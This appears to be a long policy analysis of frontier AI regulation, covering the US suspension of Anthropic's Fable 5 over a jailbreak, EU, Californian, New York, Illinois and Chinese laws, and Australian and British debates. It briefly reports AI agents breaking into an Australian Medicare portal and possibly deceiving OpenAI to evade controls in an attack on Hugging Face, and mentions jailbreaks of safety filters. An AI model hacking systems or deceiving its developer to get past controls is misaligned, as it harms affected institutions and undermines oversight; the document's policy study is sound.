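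The government may have meant the letter to control only the dangerous answers that a model can produce, such as working attack code, without claiming authority over every AI model. That narrower aim would be easier to defend, but the licence requirement covered all uses of Fable 5, including drafting a contract.

The regulation behind the military-intelligence ground names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from everywhere. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog on executive power points out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It suggests that Anthropic might have qualified for an exception covering widely available software. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. A spy agency could also sign up through a friendly country,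 which is an argument for a broad ban, but that argument would justify extending almost any country-specific rule to the whole world.

Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's legal position was. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with constitutional protection for speech, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government plausibly had the authority but found the facts unclear.

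Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. The company had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada who lost access. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*, that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export, and the government can claim again that it is.

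### Was the danger real?

The government had good reason to take a jailbreak of Fable 5 seriously. Only filters kept the public from Mythos's hacking ability. A small hole in them could lead to a larger one, and AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, although it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

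In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for acting quickly. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology. If officials believe that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to suspend access first and settle the technical merits later, because officials can lift a mistaken suspension but can't take back an attack tool once someone has it.

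Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked no special capability, since less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could launch one, because every safeguard in use has some weakness of this kind.

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and a former security chief at Facebook, agreed. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

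An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not passed Mythos's level of ability. That may be true of the models as a whole, but it doesn't address the point about what the jailbreak unlocked. Sacks had also argued weeks earlier that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. Based on the public evidence, the critics were right about Amazon's technique. Officials may have had secret evidence of a larger danger, in which case someone with the right clearance and expertise needed to check it.

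Some critics suspected the government of holding a grudge, since Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Sacks denied any connection. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. Hostility could still be one reason the government treated Anthropic more harshly.

### Permission in practice

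Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, argued that a scheme the government called voluntary had turned into compulsory approval. He wrote of frontier companies in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". Executive Order 14409 and statements by senior officials had seemed to allow Anthropic to go ahead, but Ball thought the company should have known better than to rely on either during a bitter dispute with the administration.

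A reader of Ball's essay asked what else Anthropic could have done. The company had already briefed security agencies, and even if it had waited for the formal review, officials could have passed the model and then turned against the company when someone found a partial jailbreak. The objection is strong, particularly if the government did approve Fable 5 before launch.

The White House responded that "no such permission is required or granted", Axios reported as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. That seems legally correct, since no statute made OpenAI wait. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a House committee a different impression in July. When a member asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination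 of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026).

His answer is the best evidence for calling the system de facto licensing, because his bureau would impose the penalty. The label fits models at about Mythos's level. In June an official told Axios that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. The label fits less capable models poorly, since officials said those didn't raise the same concern.

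Some of the administration's allies were uneasy about this direction. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic a month earlier, warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

### What a set process would have supplied

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ball similarly pointed to the FDA, which can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in law, must explain the refusal in writing and faces appeals. Most of these safeguards were missing in June.

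Nobody had set a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point. Officials might have scored it differently, but both sides would have known what they disagreed about. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had tested every company's models against the same standard.

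Anthropic also didn't get the evidence in writing before it had to act. It saw a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, but it said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In his letter, Lutnick cited a general fear about foreign military intelligence but didn't explain how the jailbreak led to it. A company can't easily fix a problem, or show that there isn't one, if it has to work out for itself what the problem is.

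The government had a competent examiner in CAISI, but it is unclear what part CAISI played before the order. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI but described no test. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, and said the rules for is-informed letters didn't require it. The four House members had asked about a separate requirement for interagency consultation and public notice in the statute on emerging technologies. Ball complained that judging a jailbreak is technical work, and that busy political officials with a low opinion of the company had ended up doing it.

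Anthropic had a 90-minute deadline, while the order was to last "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, but Lutnick had set himself no deadline and could have kept them for a year.

Finally, there was no clear way to appeal. Anthropic could apply for licences, but the House members had to ask what criteria the department would use and how long a decision would take. Customers had even less protection, because they had no part in the talks and no right to notice. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to bring them back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He didn't say who would decide whether either had happened, or promise the company a hearing beforehand.

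## What do existing laws require before a model is released?

No AI-specific law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The EU and three American states require companies to assess their models and report the results, but only the EU expressly empowers an authority to take a model off the market. China comes closer to requiring permission, although its tests mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public.

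### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The duties apply even to small companies, foreign companies that offer such a model in the EU, and developers that publish their model's weights.

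Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mostly to delay separate rules on high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, but it did not propose changes to Article 55.

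The Act doesn't name particular tests. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission in another way that it meets them.

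Companies that sign must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance how much of each risk they would accept, and may release the model only if they judge that it stays within those limits.

The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable because the field is small, but a company that offers evaluators poor terms is more likely to find nobody.

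Before launch, the company writes a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must give this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. It can do so on launch day, and it doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first, so the full report for a launch on 1 October 2026 could arrive as late as 22 October.

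The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The company may have to provide access to the model through an API or by other means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it does so, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding.

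A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

This process would have given Anthropic several protections it lacked in June. The Commission has to state its exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond beforehand, though in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear from the company afterwards. But the code's reporting deadlines give the Commission little chance to notice a danger before a launch.

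### What California dropped

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than EU law by forbidding a company to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks that did $500 million in damage. Before training began, the company would have needed a way to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop violations and fine the company.

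Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to design a new policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

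Legislators weakened the new bill, SB 53, considerably before Newsom signed it in September 2025. One draft required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law requires neither audits nor the "kill switch" that Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* lists among the provisions of earlier proposals. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential.

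Some of these changes made the law easier to comply with. A company can tell whether it has published a report, whereas it might not know until after a disaster whether a court would call a risk unreasonable. But the ban on unreasonable risk was the part of SB 1047 that applied directly to release decisions, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the previous year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

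The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

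A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators, and weighs all this when deciding whether to release a model. The law doesn't specify what any of these practices should be, so a company could comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

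By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. Google would have broken this rule with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it published the safety report after releasing the model.

This duty applies to restricted releases as well as public ones. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's preview of Mythos probably counted as deployment, because the organisations that received the model used it to find flaws in their own software.

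SB 53's strongest provision makes a company's own framework enforceable. If the framework rules out releasing a model with a certain test result and the company releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue. Before 2026 the company would mostly have risked embarrassment. But a company can rewrite its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 30 March.

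The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A fine of this size would not change the decision of the company in the earlier example, which would lose $60 million in sales by waiting two months. It may still matter to a company that wants to avoid lawsuits or sell to governments.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, and most of the accidents with AI agents in 2026 hurt nobody physically. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls,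 the deception had materially raised catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

### Trusting and verifying

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a response to what they call an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. The evidence that companies must disclose under SB 53 can help legislators write better rules later.

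This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, especially while experts disagree about which tests work. But the argument depends on the quality of the evidence, and SB 53 gives officials few ways to check what companies tell them. No provision lets the Office of Emergency Services test a model or inspect a company's records. The attorney general can sue over a materially false or misleading statement, but not if the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The state would probably need an insider's help to find a statement it could sue over.

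The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A salesperson who learned of a suppressed test result would therefore have less protection than the person who ran the test.

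Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a beginning. They want California to strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation, make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could then speed up until no one can follow it.

### New York

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed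 the amendments in March 2026. The amended law closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as SB 53 and similar rules on frameworks and reports. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act does not require audits or protect whistleblowers.

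From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives officials no grounds to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

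New York's main advantage over California may be its regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the filing requirement and receive the reports. Large AI developers will fund the office. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could demand more information without new legislation, but the office couldn't use this power to block a release.

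### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that first passes the revenue threshold after that date gets 90 days before the audit duty applies.

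Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no copies or notes.

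The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power to do their job. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy, and may have to sue to learn more about a vague finding.

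Under these provisions, the company can't skip the audit or withhold the report, as it can under the voluntary arrangements. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own framework, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test any model. A company could therefore get a favourable report by fully following a lax framework, and Stelling and colleagues gave every framework they graded a low score.

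The timing also limits how much an audit can affect a release. Suppose a company launches a model in March 2028 without running a test that its framework promised. If the auditor starts work in November, customers could have been using the model for nine months before anyone outside the company notices the missing test. The company might still run the test in March to avoid being caught later.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The ban clearly covers owning shares, but it's less certain whether it covers other kinds of dependence. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model access for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor that needed similar help would depend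 on the company without owning any part of it.

California is building a supply of auditors without requiring anyone to use them. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up Independent Verification Organizations that can test frontier models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, the same day the Illinois audit duty begins. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Companies looking for an auditor to meet the Illinois requirement may well start with the California lists.

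### Three states and the rest of the country

The three state laws will affect users beyond those states, since a company is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for different states. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a "de facto national compliance standard".

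A federal challenge could weaken state requirements. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. All three states accept federal rules in place of some or all of their own if the federal rules are at least equivalent, though Illinois accepts them only if they also include independent audits.

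### China

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general-purpose chatbots. They set no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small company's chatbot can need the same review as a frontier model.

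The provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A technical document from 2024 sets out what to test and lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of privacy or copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A national standard based on the document followed in November 2025.

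It also sets numerical pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The company also shouldn't use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

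A provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The provider then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them and can test the model before passing the application to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process. A company that builds a product on a model that has already passed can usually go through a simpler local registration.

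China calls the process "filing", but in practice it works much like approval. The country's general rules on algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after launch, but officials have expected providers of public chatbots to finish filing before opening them to everyone. Officials can ask for changes and withhold the filing number until they are satisfied. If a provider breaks the rules, the regulator can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service, and the provider may also be fined under other laws.

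The Chinese system is evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI products against fixed standards before launch, but it is weaker evidence that a government could do the same for catastrophic risks. Officials can check fairly easily whether an answer about Chinese politics is acceptable, but testing whether a model could help an expert build a weapon takes specialists and much more time. A model could pass the Chinese tests and still be very good at hacking. The measures also regulate services, so it is unclear whether a company that only publishes a model's weights has to file.

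### Internal use

All three American laws require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. New York and Illinois officials have to agree to some of the arrangements, while a company in California can choose any other "reasonable" schedule. The summaries are confidential, and the company doesn't have to publish anything about a model that only its own staff use.

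The reports would give officials some information about models the public has never heard of, which the federal framework mostly doesn't do. But they might arrive after the risky use begins. For example, a company could start using a powerful model for research in January and send its summary in March.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but its preamble indicates that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on this part of the Act, says many of its most important provisions can reasonably be read in more than one way, according to LawAI. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to assess risks during development as well as at launch, so the gap before release is smaller for them. China's measures exempt companies that develop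 or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

### Models and companies below the thresholds

A threshold based on training compute gets less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly not have been covered by the three state laws, just as it would not have been covered by SB 1047. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model below the EU's threshold without a new law.

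The American revenue threshold leaves out a different group, new companies with billions of dollars from investors and no customers. Such a company could train one of the most powerful models without having to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, submit to an audit. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The threshold protects start-ups from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford when investors pay for the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on spending, which would cover such a company.

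### Stopping a model in an emergency

Suppose a company in California releases a model and learns the next day that attackers are using it to shut down hospitals. If lives are in imminent danger, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It will probably choose to restrict the model. If it refuses, none of the three state laws gives an official the power to order it to stop. The attorney general could sue for a penalty if the company had broken its own framework, and might look for a remedy in another law, since these laws leave other legal powers intact. The federal government could use export controls again, but that would raise the same legal doubts as it did in June.

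The European Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and in an urgent case could act before a full hearing. Withdrawal would remove the model from the EU market but wouldn't stop people using it elsewhere. China's regulator could suspend a service available there. Neither regulator could do much about a model whose weights were already public.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants "well-defined government response capabilities" in place before the next major incident. His colleagues Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock have proposed a broader strategy called "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the expertise, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. An emergency power fits this strategy well because it costs companies little unless a government uses it. The June order was expensive partly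 because the government had one afternoon to adapt a law written for another purpose.

### The laws compared

| Law | Models and companies covered | Required testing | Outside check | Power over a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | State-of-the-art evaluation, including attacks on the model | Under the Code of Practice, yes, with exceptions; the Commission can also test | No approval needed; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
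| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Not required; the company discloses any | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Not required; the company discloses any | None based on a model's safety; the company must file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
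| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly independent audit of compliance | None based on a model's safety; the company must file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| China, Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion, of any size | Mostly the content of answers and training data | The regulator reviews the assessment and can test the model | In practice, the service waits for its filing; the regulator can suspend it | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |

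## Can a country that hosts no leading AI company require testing?

The European Union can make demands of American AI companies because few of them would give up a market of about 450 million people. Britain has about 70 million people and Australia about 28 million, and both rely mostly on frontier models from abroad. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) In November 2026 Australia announced that it would require independent testing anyway. A month later a British minister refused to do the same, warning that Britain could lose access to the models.

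### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in September and complained to Sam Altman about OpenAI's late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been breached. Albanese said that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

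The delay angered officials most. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra too. A reporting deadline for companies would shorten only OpenAI's part of the delay. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report, because the breach injured nobody.

### What Australia plans to require

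The Australian government had announced national AI standards in July, before it knew about the breach, promising protection for creative workers and clear rules for data centres (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*). By early October it was consulting on mandatory standards that covered the safety of frontier models and data centres' use of power and water (International Business Times, 2026, *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*).

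On 10 November Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. Companies will have to report security breaches and accept independent checks of their frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). These are among six duties that developers of the most advanced models would have to meet to operate in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government says the duties will build trust and attract investment, the opposite of what British ministers expect from a law of their own.

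The plan would cover OpenAI or Anthropic because they do business in Australia, even though they build their models in California. But an agent can attack an Australian website from anywhere, so a company with no customers in Australia could cause the same kind of breach, and the regulator would have little power over it.

Nothing is mandatory yet, and when Albanese made the announcement, the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects it in early 2027 and notes that the government hasn't specified the civil penalties. Mills (2026) also points out, in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, that the government hasn't said which test methods would satisfy the rule. Whether the law affects releases will depend largely on whether the tests have to happen beforehand and what the regulator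 can do about a bad result. If a company can submit a model a month after launch and keep selling it whatever the testers find, the law will produce information but won't affect the release.

### Britain's missing law

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but more than two years later Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety.

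In October 2025 a government minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the "point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays, because a health regulator understands the risks. But a health regulator has no reason to examine an unreleased general-purpose model, and a model that is good at hacking threatens hospitals, banks and power stations at once.

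Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. Members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

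The most detailed case came in November from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law. The government has no statutory right to examine a model, no power to halt a release and no guarantee of hearing about an accident. Companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before a launch, and irreversible releases have too few safeguards. The committee praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

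On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much.

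Ministers haven't ruled out every kind of law. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". To show that expertise matters as much as legislation, he recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has the expertise, but unlike those inspectors, who had a legal right to enter a mill, it has no right to see a model.

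### Reynolds's refusal

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain might pass a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He added that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials also fear that creating a regulator could end the early access that American companies voluntarily give AISI.

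Reynolds's argument is strongest when the danger comes from abroad. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and its developer doesn't release it in Britain, to avoid a British test. Criminals in other countries can still use the model against British hospitals, but the hospitals' own security staff can't use it to find the flaws first.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Governments already do this with imported cars and medicines. A British law could require a test before a model is sold in Britain, though it couldn't stop a launch in San Francisco. His committee also thinks that AI will spread through the British economy only if people trust it, so it sees safety rules as a way to increase AI's use.

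Byrne is right about what Parliament can do, but companies may respond by staying away, as Reynolds says. That risk depends on what the law requires. A duty to report accidents places very little burden on a company and requires no early access to a model. Handing over a version without safeguards is a greater burden, because a leak could be disastrous, and waiting for a regulator's approval could be greater still. Reynolds's objection is a reason to be careful about an approval regime, but it doesn't do much to explain why Britain lacks a duty to report accidents.

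### When Washington asked companies to wait

Britain had already learned in September that it could lose early access even if it passed no law. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that had been clearing companies' trusted partners.

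A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the same policy had earlier left AISI enough time to test Fable 5 before its launch in June.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. It didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. The request wasn't an order, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously because export controls had forced the company to switch off two models in June.

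Testing in sequence can use up the time before a launch. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 October and plans to release it on 1 November. If American agencies take 30 days, Britain's AISI gets the model on 31 October. AISI can still look for flaws after the launch, but the company can no longer fix them before release. AISI would also have no time before the launch to warn the owners of British power stations about a new kind of attack.

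On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies didn't immediately comment, and the report didn't explain the change.

The episode weakens Reynolds's argument. He treats the lack of a British law as a condition of access, but Britain had no such law and still lost early access because of a US government decision. Another US decision, unrelated to British law, had also cut off Britain and every other foreign country from Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June.

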